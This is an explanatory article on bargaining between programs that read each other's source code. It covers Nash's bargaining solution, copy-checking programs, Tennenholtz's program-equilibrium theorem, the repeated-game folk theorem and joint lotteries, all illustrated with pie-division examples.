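# Bargaining between programs that read each other's source code: which divisions can be sustained

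## What does it mean to bargain through programs that read each other?

Bargaining between programs that read each other's source code is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two parties have something of value to divide, and each submits a computer program to bargain on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a demand, and the two demands determine what each party gets. The party that writes or chooses a program and receives its payoff is called the principal. Game theorists call the setting a program game, or an open-source game, after software whose code anyone can inspect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

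The "programs" can also be human institutions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the same mathematics to them, since one company can read another's bylaws before dealing with it. In either case, reading lets a bargainer attach conditions to a demand. For example, a program can demand 60 from one kind of opponent and 100 from another, and the opponent's program can check this before it acts.

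### The bargaining problem

The standard description of bargaining comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. Two people can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and each fully knows the other's preferences. Each possible arrangement gives a pair of payoffs, one per person, which measure how much each person values that arrangement. These pairs are the feasible payoffs. One of them is the disagreement payoff, which is what each person gets if there is no deal. Nash set it at zero for both, which he could do because a scale of preferences has no natural zero.

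These numbers also take account of risk. Nash built them so that an even chance of two arrangements is worth the average of the two. Lotteries therefore fill the gaps between arrangements: if one side or the other could take the whole of an object that nobody can cut, a coin toss gives each of them half its value in expectation. (In geometric terms, the set of feasible payoffs is convex.)

An outcome is efficient if no change would make one side better off without making the other worse off. When two sides divide a pie of 100, efficiency means only that their shares add up to 100. Splits of 99 to 1 and 50 to 50 are both efficient, so efficiency rules out waste but doesn't determine how much each side gets.

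Nash wanted a definite answer to that quarrel as well. A function that picks one outcome from every bargaining problem is a fair-division rule (economists say "bargaining solution"), and his rule picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains:

(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

Suppose two sides are dividing a pie of 100 and get nothing if talks fail. The product of their payoffs is 900 for a 90–10 split, 2,400 for a 60–40 split and 2,500 for an even split, which is the maximum. Attitudes to risk can change which split maximizes the product. If A dislikes risk, so that A's payoff from an amount *x* is its square root, while B's payoff is the amount B receives, the product is √*x* × (100 − *x*), which peaks when A gets a third of the pie.

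Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Under his rule, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56, so the Nash rule does not simply maximise the total.

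Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that he thought any reasonable settlement should meet. No other feasible outcome should be better for both sides. If the problem looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally. Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen should not affect the settlement, and neither should changing the units used to measure either side's payoffs.

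The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the players and has one edge on the line where payoffs add up to 2. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and efficiency would make (1, 1) the solution. Shrinking the square to the actual feasible set removes only options that the bargainers had not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

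### The Nash demand game

The conditions determine a point without describing any negotiation. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950; published in *Econometrica* in January 1953) also derived a solution by modeling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game, in which each side chooses its own moves. The simplest game of this kind is the Nash demand game, in which both sides name a demand at the same time. If the two demands fit within the pie, each side gets what it demanded; otherwise each gets the disagreement payoff. With a pie of 100 and disagreement payoffs of zero, demands of 55 and 40 are both met and leave 5 unclaimed, while demands of 55 and 50 give both sides nothing.

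The usual way to analyze such a game is to find its Nash equilibria, the pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Demands of 60 by A and 40 by B are one example. If A asks for more than 60, the demands total more than 100 and A gets 0; if A asks for less, A gets less. The same is true for B. The same reasoning applies to every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, including 99–1 and 1–99, so all of them are equilibria. A pair that adds up to less than 100 is not, because either side could safely ask for the remainder.

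Demands that add up to more than 100 usually fail the test too. If B demands 70, A does better by asking for 30 than by asking for more. The one exception is when both sides demand 100. Each leaves the other nothing, so neither can gain by changing its demand alone, and the pie is wasted.

If the players may randomise, they can also waste part of the total on average. Suppose each side demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. A player who demands 30 always gets it. A player who demands 70 gets it only when the other side demands 30, so the average payoff is 3/7 of 70, which is also 30. No other demand does better, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Both sides demand 70 about a third of the time and get nothing, so together they expect 60 out of a possible 100.

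The demand game has far too many equilibria, and most of this problem exists even without programs. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that economists long attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability". They also show that commitments leave the division undetermined. If player 1 could commit to hold out for some share, player 2 could do no better than commit to the rest, whatever that share is. Like the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often make such commitments, because a bargainer who calls an offer final may well prefer to keep talking once the other side has refused it.

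Their remedy is to model a sequence of offers and counter-offers between impatient players who cannot bind themselves. Under fairly mild conditions, that game has a single credible outcome, which approaches an even split as the time between offers shrinks if the two players are equally patient and value money alike. A program, by contrast, is fixed once its principal submits it. It therefore supplies the commitment that Schelling doubted, which is a reason to expect the indeterminacy to return.

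### The program game

The construction has two levels. The base game is the game whose actions finally get played, here the naming of demands. The program game sits above it, and in it each principal's move is to submit a program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set it out in a form that carries over directly. Start with a set of admissible programs. For any two programs *p* and *q* in the set, write run(*p*, *q*) for the action that *p* outputs when it receives the text of *q*. If A submits *p* and B submits *q*, then

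- A's demand is run(*p*, *q*),
- B's demand is run(*q*, *p*),
- and each principal's payoff is whatever the base game pays for that pair of demands.

The definition requires every run to end. This is a real restriction, because the most natural program simulates its opponent and then responds to the result. If both principals submit such a program, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and neither ever outputs a demand. Howard pointed out this regress in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and required each program to answer within a set time or number of steps. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every valid program halts, and gave anyone who submits an invalid program a payoff worse than any result of the base game. Duclaux and colleagues instead assume a "mutually halting" set, in which every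 program halts and outputs an action against every other.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game: a pair of programs such that neither principal gains by submitting a different one while the other's stays the same. In symbols, (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if, for every admissible *p*′ and *q*′,

U_A(*p*, *q*) ≥ U_A(*p*′, *q*) and U_B(*p*, *q*) ≥ U_B(*p*, *q*′),

where U_A and U_B are the principals' payoffs.

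The principals make the strategic choice, because each program's text already determines what it will do against every possible opponent. Critch and colleagues therefore describe the upper level as a game between the designers. The designers submit their programs at the same time, and neither sees the other's beforehand. Only the programs read each other. If B could read A's program before writing its own, the game would have a first and a second mover.

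In the program game, a deviation can also change the opponent's response. When a principal changes a program, the opposing program stays fixed, but it reads the new text and may answer it differently. In the plain demand game, a player who changes a demand still faces the same opposing demand.

Principals may leave this power unused. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises carries over to the program game. Each side submits a constant program, which ignores its input and always plays the same action. Against a constant program, the other side gains nothing by submitting a program that responds to its input. All the splits of the demand game therefore carry over, and so does the equilibrium in which both programs always demand 100 and neither principal gets anything, even though each program can read the other.

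### Programs that check for a copy

The first use that theorists found for reading was in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a game in which self-interest defeats both players. In Howard's version, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other side does, so mutual defection is the only ordinary equilibrium. Now let both principals submit this program:

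```
if other_program == this_program:
    play Cooperate
else:
    play Defect
```

Because the texts match, both programs cooperate and each principal gets 2. If one principal submits any other program, the opposing program defects and that principal gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game played only once. A program that plays its part of an agreed outcome against an exact copy of itself and punishes any other program is called a copy-checking program, or CliqueBot.

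Several people arrived at this idea separately. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who wear a full description of themselves on their foreheads. Howard was interested in an old argument for cooperation, which held that two perfectly rational players in the same position must choose alike and should therefore both cooperate. He replaced the players with programs to give "alike" an exact meaning, and called his copy-checker MIRROR. He imagined a tournament in which five MIRROR programs and five constant defectors each meet every other program once. Each MIRROR program scores 13 points and each defector 9. As the article went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had already established the result, and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in an unpublished 1984 paper.

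Howard also had to show that such a program can exist. A program cannot contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on without end. His solution is a BASIC program with 18 lines of instructions followed by the same 18 lines stored as data. The program goes through the stored lines twice, once to rebuild its instructions and once to rebuild its data section, and compares each rebuilt line with the opponent's text. If every line matches, the opponent is a copy.

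Ariel Rubinstein extended the construction beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1998, in work on games between computing machines. Tennenholtz gave program equilibrium its name. He drew on John von Neumann's early work on computers for the idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's programming language has a built-in term for a program's own text, so a program can compare its text with its opponent's in one line. He also proved a general theorem about which payoffs programs can sustain.

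A version for the demand game needs one more ingredient. The two programs must be identical, yet they must make different demands unless the split is even. Tennenholtz solved this by letting a program look up which player submitted it. For a 60–40 division, both principals submit:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    if my_role == "A": demand 60
    if my_role == "B": demand 40
else:
    demand 100
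```

If B submits a program with different text, A's program detects the mismatch and demands 100. B then gets 0 instead of 40, because any positive demand is incompatible with A's and a demand of 0 earns 0. By the same reasoning, A cannot gain by switching programs and giving up its 60, and the argument works for any other split of the pie.

The 60–40 split was already an equilibrium of the plain demand game. The program changes what happens to a principal who asks for a different share. Suppose B submits a constant program that demands 50. A human bargainer who foresaw this would settle for the other 50, since half the pie is better than nothing. A's copy-checker reads B's program and still demands 100, which leaves both A and B with nothing. Because carrying out this threat hurts A too, it is credible only because the program cannot change its response.

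The same rigidity is dangerous when the principals have not agreed on a text. Suppose A submits the program above while B submits a version with the roles reversed, 40 for A and 60 for B. Each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself, but when the two are paired, each finds a mismatch and demands 100, so both principals get nothing. This can happen even when the principals agree on the shares, because, as Howard noted, a few extra spaces in one line make a different program. Later designs avoid this weakness by testing what the other program does instead of comparing its text.

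## Which divisions of a pie can programs hold in equilibrium?

The copy-checking program for a 60–40 split works just as well for many other outcomes, and Tennenholtz proved a theorem that identifies all of them. It applies to any game in which each player has a finite number of actions. For two players, a program equilibrium with a given pair of payoffs exists if and only if the pair passes two tests:

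- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some pair of strategies in the base game produces them.
- Each player gets at least its floor, which is the most it can secure when the other side does its best to hold it down.

Neither test requires a division to be fair or efficient. A division can pass both while giving one side almost everything or leaving most of the pie unclaimed.

The strategies that produce the payoffs may be random, but each side must randomise independently, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state explicitly in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. This excludes some average payoffs that only a shared coin toss could produce. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Rubinstein had already given a theorem of the same kind in 1998.

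### The floor

Tennenholtz's name for the floor is the "threat point". Most game theorists call it the minimax payoff, after the way to compute it. For player B it is

floor of B = min over A's strategies of [ max over B's actions of B's payoff ].

The inner step fixes a strategy for A and finds B's best reply to it. The outer step then picks the strategy for A that makes this best reply worth least to B. The definition favors B in one respect, because B knows the punishment before replying. This suits the program game, where B's program can read the punishment in A's source code.

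In Howard's Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 1 for each player. A's harshest move against B is to defect. B's best reply is then to defect too, which earns B 1, whereas B could earn 3 if A cooperated.

Sometimes the harshest punishment is random. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which a trend setter and a copier each pick one of two styles. The trend setter gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match, and the copier gets the reverse. Either can also give up, which earns nothing. If the copier commits to one style, the trend setter picks the other and gets 3. If the copier picks each style half the time, the trend setter averages 2 with either style, so the trend setter's floor is 2.

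Tennenholtz's programs can punish in this way because they output probabilities, and the computer draws the action afterwards. The opposing program can read that the odds are even but can't predict which action the computer will draw.

### Why the theorem holds

Take any pair of payoffs that passes both tests. Since the payoffs are feasible, there is a pair of strategies that produces them, one for A and one for B. Call these the agreed strategies. Next, find a punishment for each role: for A, a strategy that holds B down to B's floor, and for B, a strategy that holds A down to A's floor. Tennenholtz writes all four strategies into a single text, which both principals submit. For two players it amounts to this:

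```
if other_program == this_program:
    play the agreed strategy for my_role
else:
    play the punishment strategy for my_role
```

When both principals submit this text, they get the agreed payoffs.

Suppose that B submits a different text while A keeps the original. A's program finds a mismatch and plays the punishment. B's new program can read exactly what A's program will do, but no program can do better than reply optimally to the punishment, which earns B its floor. The agreement already gave B at least that much, so B gains nothing by switching. The same argument applies to A.

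This shows that programs can sustain every payoff pair that passes the tests. Tennenholtz's written proof stops there, but the theorem also requires that they sustain no other pairs. Any pair they sustain must be feasible, because two programs can only produce the payoffs of the strategies they output. Now suppose that some equilibrium gave B less than its floor. B could switch to a constant program that plays its safest strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. A's program could respond to the new text as harshly as possible, but it couldn't push B below that guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the guarantee equals the floor in any finite two-player game where the players can randomise. B would therefore gain by switching, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

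The guarantee and the floor coincide because players can choose at random. For example, by picking each style half the time, the trend setter averages at least 2 whatever the copier does, and the copier can hold that average down to 2. If both had to choose a style for certain, the trend setter could guarantee only 1, and the copier could hold the trend setter only to 3.

A real computer stores probabilities to a limited number of binary digits, so it can only approximate a strategy that calls for a probability of, say, one third. Tennenholtz notes this and sets it aside because the argument adapts easily.

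The theorem is known for showing that programs can sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also shows that they can sustain a very lopsided division of the gains from cooperation. Suppose the agreed strategies have A always cooperate and B cooperate only half the time. A then averages 1 and B averages 2.5. Both payoffs reach the floor of 1, so a copy-checking program sustains this arrangement, although A does no better than under mutual defection. The arrangement is also efficient, because no other arrangement would help one player without hurting the other.

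### The plain pie

Tennenholtz's worked example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The pie results below are derived from his theorem and don't appear in his paper.

Because the theorem assumes a finite number of actions, let the demands be whole numbers from 0 to 100. If there is no deal, both sides get 0. B's floor is 0, because a demand of 100 by A leaves B with nothing, and no outcome gives B less. By symmetry, A's floor is also 0.

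With both floors at zero, the second test excludes nothing, so programs can sustain every division that fits within the pie. On a graph with A's payoff on one axis and B's on the other, these divisions fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100). The efficient splits lie along the sloping edge, where the payoffs add up to 100, and every other point in the triangle wastes part of the pie.

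In whole numbers, the triangle contains 5,151 divisions, of which 101 are efficient. A finer unit of account would fill in the gaps between them. The copy-checking argument doesn't depend on the unit, since it needs only a definite pair of demands and the threat to demand everything. (Kalai and colleagues likewise call it straightforward to extend their own theorem on conditional commitments to games with infinitely many strategies.)

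Consider a division that no sensible pair of bargainers would want, in which each side takes 30 and 40 goes to waste. Both principals submit:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    demand 30
else:
    demand 100
```

In the plain demand game, this outcome would not be an equilibrium, because if A demands 30, B can demand 70 and get it. Here, B can't ask for more without changing its program's text, and if the text changes, A's program demands 100 and B gets 0 instead of 30. This happens whether B asks for all of the remaining 40 or just one extra unit. Both principals would be better off if they switched together to a version that demands 50, but an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one side at a time.

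A's program can sustain this outcome with a smaller threat than demanding 100. Demanding 70 is enough to stop B from asking for 31, because the two demands clash. But 70 is still far more than the 30 that A takes from a copy, so A's program must treat a copy and a deviator differently, which it can do only by reading the other program.

In the demand game, programs need to read each other's code only to sustain inefficient splits. In an efficient 60–40 split, for example, A must demand at least 60 to deter B from demanding 41, and A already demands 60. A program that always demands 60 therefore deters B as well as a copy-checker does.

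Counting the equilibria confirms this. In the plain demand game, all 101 efficient splits are already equilibria. So is the outcome in which both players demand everything, which Anbarci, Rong and Roy call the "chilling-effect" equilibrium in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*. The constant programs of Duclaux and colleagues preserve all of these. As long as the players make definite demands, programs that read each other's code add only the other 5,049 whole-number divisions, all of which waste part of the pie.

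The condition about definite demands matters because players who randomise can waste part of the pie even without programs, as they do when both mix between demanding 30 and 70. The shares need not be equal. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) lists an equilibrium in which one side mixes between 30 and 40 and the other between 60 and 70. In the demand game, if A demands 30 with probability 6/7 and B demands 60 with probability 3/4, then A expects 30 from either of its demands and B expects 60 from either of its own, so 10 is wasted on average.

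The same recipe reaches any pair of positive payoffs *x* and *y* that add up to less than 100:

- A demands *x* with probability *y*/(100 − *x*), and 100 − *y* otherwise.
- B demands *y* with probability *x*/(100 − *y*), and 100 − *x* otherwise.

A's lower demand, *x*, always succeeds because B never asks for more than 100 − *x*. A's higher demand succeeds just often enough to yield *x* on average, so A has no reason to prefer one to the other. The same is true of B. In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen credit the economist David Malueg with showing how large this family of random equilibria is.

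Programs, then, sustain practically no average payoffs, wasteful or efficient, that the demand game doesn't already sustain without them. They do change how the waste occurs. Two sides that expect 30 each without programs are gambling that their demands won't clash. Programs instead give each side 30 every time and leave 40 unclaimed, which is safer for both principals but wastes just as much on average.

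This fits poorly with the usual reason for studying program equilibrium. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains that people in the field are looking for good equilibria, and that the setup appeals to them because it offers an escape from the bad outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The demand game's problem is that it has too many stable outcomes, not that it traps players in a bad one. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't solve this problem, since it identifies which divisions programs can sustain but not which of them the principals will choose.

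### When failure pays something

Bargainers can often get something elsewhere if the talks fail. Suppose the pie is still worth 100, but without a deal A can get 30 and B can get 10.

These amounts become the new floors. If A's program demands 100, B's best reply is to let the talks fail and collect 10. A can't push B any lower, because B can always demand 100 itself, which gets it 10 if the demands clash and the whole pie if A demands nothing. The same reasoning puts A's floor at 30.

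Programs can now sustain only the divisions that give A at least 30 and B at least 10. A copy-checking program could still prescribe a 95–5 split, but that split is no longer sustainable because B would get 10 instead of 5 by submitting a constant program that demands 100. The sustainable divisions form a smaller triangle, with corners at (30, 10), (90, 10) and (30, 70). The two minimums take up 40 of the pie, and the remaining 60 can go to either side, be split between them or be wasted.

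As in the plain pie, all the efficient divisions in this triangle are equilibria even without programs, since neither side wants to upset a deal that gives it at least as much as failure would. The wasteful divisions, apart from breakdown itself, are again equilibria only with programs. For example, programs can hold A at 35 and B at 15, leaving half the pie unclaimed. If B deviates, it falls back to 10 and loses only 5, and A also loses only 5 by carrying out the threat. In the plain pie, the punisher lost its entire share. Fallback options reduce the loss to both sides, but the punishment still deters because B gains nothing by deviating.

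### When either side can grab

In both versions so far, an efficient deal is self-enforcing once the two sides agree on it. Many real deals are not, because a buyer can take the goods without paying or a seller can take the money without delivering.

To represent this, we return to no-deal payoffs of zero and let each side grab instead of naming a demand. A side that grabs while the other keeps to the deal gets 80, and the other gets 0. If both grab, they damage much of what they are fighting over, and each gets 20. If the agreed split is 50–50, each side gets 50 when neither grabs, and the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

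Without programs, the only equilibrium is for both sides to grab. Grabbing earns 80 against a side that keeps to the deal and 20 against a side that grabs, so it beats any demand below 80 whatever the other side does. Once those demands are ruled out, grabbing also beats demands of 80 or more, because two such demands always clash and leave both sides with nothing. Both sides therefore grab and get 20 each, and 60 of the pie is lost. Randomising doesn't change this, because neither side has any other action worth including in the mix.

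The floor is 20 for each side. If A grabs, B's best reply is to grab back and collect 20. Demanding 100 no longer works as a punishment here, since B would respond by grabbing and get 80. The copy-checking program therefore needs a different threat. For a 70–30 division, both principals submit:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    if my_role == "A": demand 70
    if my_role == "B": demand 30
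else:
    grab
```

If B submits a program that grabs, A's program detects the change and grabs too, so B gets 20 instead of 30. B can never get the 80 that made grabbing attractive, because A's program keeps to the deal only when B's program has the same text, and that text also keeps to the deal. The same program, with different numbers, sustains every division that gives each side at least 20. The efficient ones run from 20–80 to 80–20, and none of them was an equilibrium without programs.

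The table compares the three games and counts only whole-number payoffs. For the games without programs, it includes only equilibria in which nobody randomises. All entries in the last three columns follow from the theorem.

| Base game | Equilibrium payoffs without programs | Floors (A, B) | Payoffs sustained with programs | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie of 100; no deal pays 0 and 0 | All 101 efficient splits; also 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | All 5,151 divisions that fit within the pie | 5,049 wasteful divisions, no efficient ones |
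| Pie of 100; no deal pays 30 and 10 | The 61 efficient splits that give A 30 to 90; also 30 and 10 | 30, 10 | The 1,891 divisions that give A at least 30 and B at least 10 | 1,829 wasteful divisions, no efficient ones |
| Pie of 100 with a grab option | 20 and 20 only | 20, 20 | The 1,891 divisions that give each side at least 20 | 61 efficient divisions and 1,829 wasteful ones |

In the grab game, the payoff from grabbing while the other side keeps to the deal has no effect on which divisions programs can sustain. If it were 95 instead of 80, the floors would still be 20, because the payoff from mutual grabbing sets them. If mutual grabbing paid 45 each, programs could sustain only the efficient splits between 45–55 and 55–45. If it paid 0, they could sustain every split of the pie, including one that gives A everything. Lowering this payoff doesn't make 50–50 easier to sustain, since programs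 can already sustain it, but it does let them hold one side to a much worse deal.

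## How close is this to the folk theorem of repeated games?

Tennenholtz's theorem closely follows the folk theorem, an older result about players who play the same game repeatedly. Tennenholtz noted the resemblance and saw programs as a way to apply the same ideas to a game that people play only once. His version is stronger in some respects, but it leaves out some payoffs that repeated play can reach.

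### How repetition sustains a deal

Suppose two players repeat the same base game forever, and each can see what the other did in earlier rounds. They discount the future, so a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now. The more patient the players are, the closer δ is to 1.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical statement of the theorem. For any feasible pair of payoffs that leaves each player above its floor, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players are patient enough. The proof relies on the threat that if one player departs from the agreed strategies, the other will hold that player down to its floor in every later round.

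The game with a grab option shows how much patience this takes. In that game, grabbing earns 80 against a side that keeps to the deal, and mutual grabbing earns 20 each. A side that gets *d* from the deal in every round will keep to it if

*d*/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (80 − *d*)/60.

The left side is the value of keeping the deal forever, and the right side is the value of getting 80 now and 20 in each later round. For a 50–50 split, both players need a δ of at least 1/2. For a 70–30 split, the player with 70 needs a δ of at least 1/6, and the player with 30 needs at least 5/6. A player that gets exactly its floor of 20 would keep the deal only if it did not discount the future.

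### Punishing code instead of conduct

A copy-checking program sustains the same 70–30 split in a single round, however impatient the principals are. In a repeated game, players can punish only conduct they have already seen, so a cheat keeps the gain from the first offence. A copy-checking program prevents this gain because it reads the cheat's code and grabs in the same round. The amount a player could gain by grabbing therefore matters only in the repeated game, where it determines how patient the players must be. If grabbing yielded 95, the side with 30 would need a δ of at least 13/15.

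Punishment in a repeated game is more forgiving, though, because it depends on conduct. The other side can reach its decisions in any way as long as it keeps to the deal, whereas a program that checks for an exact copy punishes any change to the text, even a harmless one.

Repeated play also needs an open-ended future to sustain cooperation. If both players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will last exactly 100 rounds, both defect in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't secure cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

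Someone also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the offender gets 0, so the punisher would rather forgive. Earlier work by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and by Rubinstein, dealt with this by threatening to punish any punisher who relents, then anyone who fails to punish that punisher, and so on. That works if the players don't discount the future. If they do, each punishment in this game has to be harsher than the one before, and lengthening a punishment eventually stops making it much harsher because distant rounds count for so little.

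Fudenberg and Maskin found a different solution for two players. After any offence, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the deal. Any lapse during the punishment restarts the count, so each player carries out the punishment because that is the quickest way back to the deal. Patient players can then sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the floors using only threats they would be willing to carry out.

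Programs need no such design, because a program can't relent once its principal has submitted it.

### Payoffs that independent programs cannot reach

Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, repeated play can produce any average of the base game's outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that the players see a public random draw and can act on the result. Without one, the players can approximate the same average by alternating between outcomes over the rounds. Tennenholtz's programs play only once, and each randomises independently of the other. In a footnote, Tennenholtz acknowledges that his theorem doesn't cover these averages and suggests mixtures of programs for further study.

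This gap makes no difference to a divisible pie, because two programs can simply demand 50 each instead of tossing a coin for the whole 100. It matters when the players can't divide the prize. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a game called fight-or-relinquish, in which each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **A relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

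Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and each player's floor is 2. The good outcomes are the two in which exactly one player fights. A fair coin toss between these two outcomes would give each player 5 on average.

Independent programs can't get there. They can give the players equal payoffs only if both fight with the same probability *p*, in which case each player expects

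2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 8*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 5/8, where it equals 3.125. Even then, both players fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time, so they miss the good outcomes more than half the time. Kalai and colleagues give the same maximum for the game between the trend setter and the copier.

Independent programs also do worse than a lottery on unequal deals. If B must get at least its floor of 2, independent programs can give A at most 4.5, whereas a lottery that favors A four times out of five would give A 8 and B 2.

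In a repeated game, the players could take turns, with one fighting and the other relinquishing in each round. The player who relinquishes gets 0 now and 10 in the next round, which is at least as good as fighting forever if δ is at least 1/4.

### How a joint lottery works

The players need a random draw that both programs can act on, but neither principal will trust a coin the other tosses. A joint lottery solves this by having both sides contribute to the draw.

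Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a precious item that the players can't divide, such as custody of a child. Each player either insists or yields. If exactly one insists, that player gets the item and a payoff of 3, and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. Each player signs a contract and encloses a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Under the contract, player 1 insists and player 2 yields if the numbers match, and the roles are reversed if they differ. By picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, either player can make the chance of a match one half, whatever the other writes, and so guarantee itself an average payoff of 2.5. If the players instead randomised independently between insisting and yielding, the highest equal payoff they could get would average 1.25 each.

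For lotteries with other odds, each side picks a number between 0 and 1. The two sides add their numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If A picks 0.7 and B picks 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. In an even lottery for fight-or-relinquish, A might fight if the result is below 0.5 and B might fight otherwise. For an 80–20 lottery, the dividing line moves to 0.8. If either side picks its number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whichever number the other side picks, so the other side can't bias the draw.

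Neither side may see the other's number before choosing its own. A program game meets this condition automatically, because the principals submit their programs at the same time and can write the numbers into the code. Each program must then ignore that line when checking whether the other is a copy, since the two numbers will almost always differ. Cooper and colleagues suggest a version in which each principal includes a random string of bits and the programs combine the two strings. For players who must exchange messages openly, Kalai and colleagues propose a cryptographic envelope. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and later reveals the factors. Until then, the others can't practically determine whether there are two or three.

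The loser of the draw in fight-or-relinquish gets 0, which is less than its floor of 2, and would prefer to fight once it knew the result. The floor applies only to a player's expected payoff before the draw. In a repeated game, a player who relinquishes can look forward to the next turn, but in a single play only the commitment stops the loser from fighting.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues used joint lotteries to prove a complete folk theorem for a broader class of commitments. They define a commitment device as anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other side's choice, such as a program or a lawyer. In their divorce example, a tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive toward everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both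 spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and the result is cooperation.

A device responds to the other side's device and never to the action that device produces. This rule prevents contradictions. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. If the promises refer to the prices the shops finally charge, no pair of prices can satisfy both. If each promise refers to the other shop's advertised price, both shops charge $450.

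The theorem covers any two-player game with finitely many actions. For each such game, Kalai and colleagues construct one set of devices whose equilibria produce every average of the game's outcomes that gives both players at least their floors. Each device in the set has three parts:

- a lottery over the outcomes of the base game,
- a number between 0 and 1,
- a fallback action.

If both devices name the same lottery, their two numbers determine its outcome and both players act on it. If the lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback action. To sustain an agreement, both players name the agreed lottery, pick their numbers uniformly at random, and draw their fallback actions from the strategy that holds the other player to its minmax payoff. A player gains nothing by changing its number, and naming another lottery triggers the punishment.

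The same set of devices supports all of these agreements. In fight-or-relinquish, the players can use it to agree on 5 each, on 8 and 2, or on 2 each. If each agreement needed its own set, whoever supplied the devices could decide the division by choosing which set to offer. Supporting all of the agreements with one set requires infinitely many devices in almost every game, but a finite set is enough if the players accept lotteries with rounded probabilities.

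The devices in this construction must output a definite action, so a player who wants to punish at random has to pick the fallback action at random before choosing a device. The other player could exploit this if their device could read that action, so Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that read it. This restriction fits poorly with programs that can read everything. Tennenholtz's programs don't have this problem because they output probabilities.

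The two approaches can be combined. If each principal writes a random number into its program for the lottery, and the program punishes probabilistically, the arguments already given yield the full set of payoffs even when every line of code is visible. The result is a mixed program equilibrium, in Duclaux and colleagues' terms, because the principals now randomise over which program to submit.

### The right to decline

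Kalai and colleagues also require that commitment be voluntary. For every action in the base game, a player must have a neutral device that plays that action whatever the other side does and doesn't reveal the action to the other side's device. A player who declines to commit can therefore play the base game as if the devices didn't exist.

An ordinary program game meets only the first condition, because the other program can read which action a constant program will play.

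*Voluntary* here means only that nobody has to use a device. A player who declines can still be punished, because the other side's device can detect the refusal and respond to it, much as a copy-checker punishes a program that always demands 50.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that players must reveal their commitments or source code to each other, which may be impractical, and that different players' commitments may be incompatible.

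### Responding to actions instead of programs

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let players choose rules that respond directly to each other's actions, such as "I go on vacation if you go". These rules may conflict. If two rules are consistent with exactly one outcome, or with one that is best for both players, that outcome occurs. Otherwise the players disagree, and each gets the worst payoff in the game.

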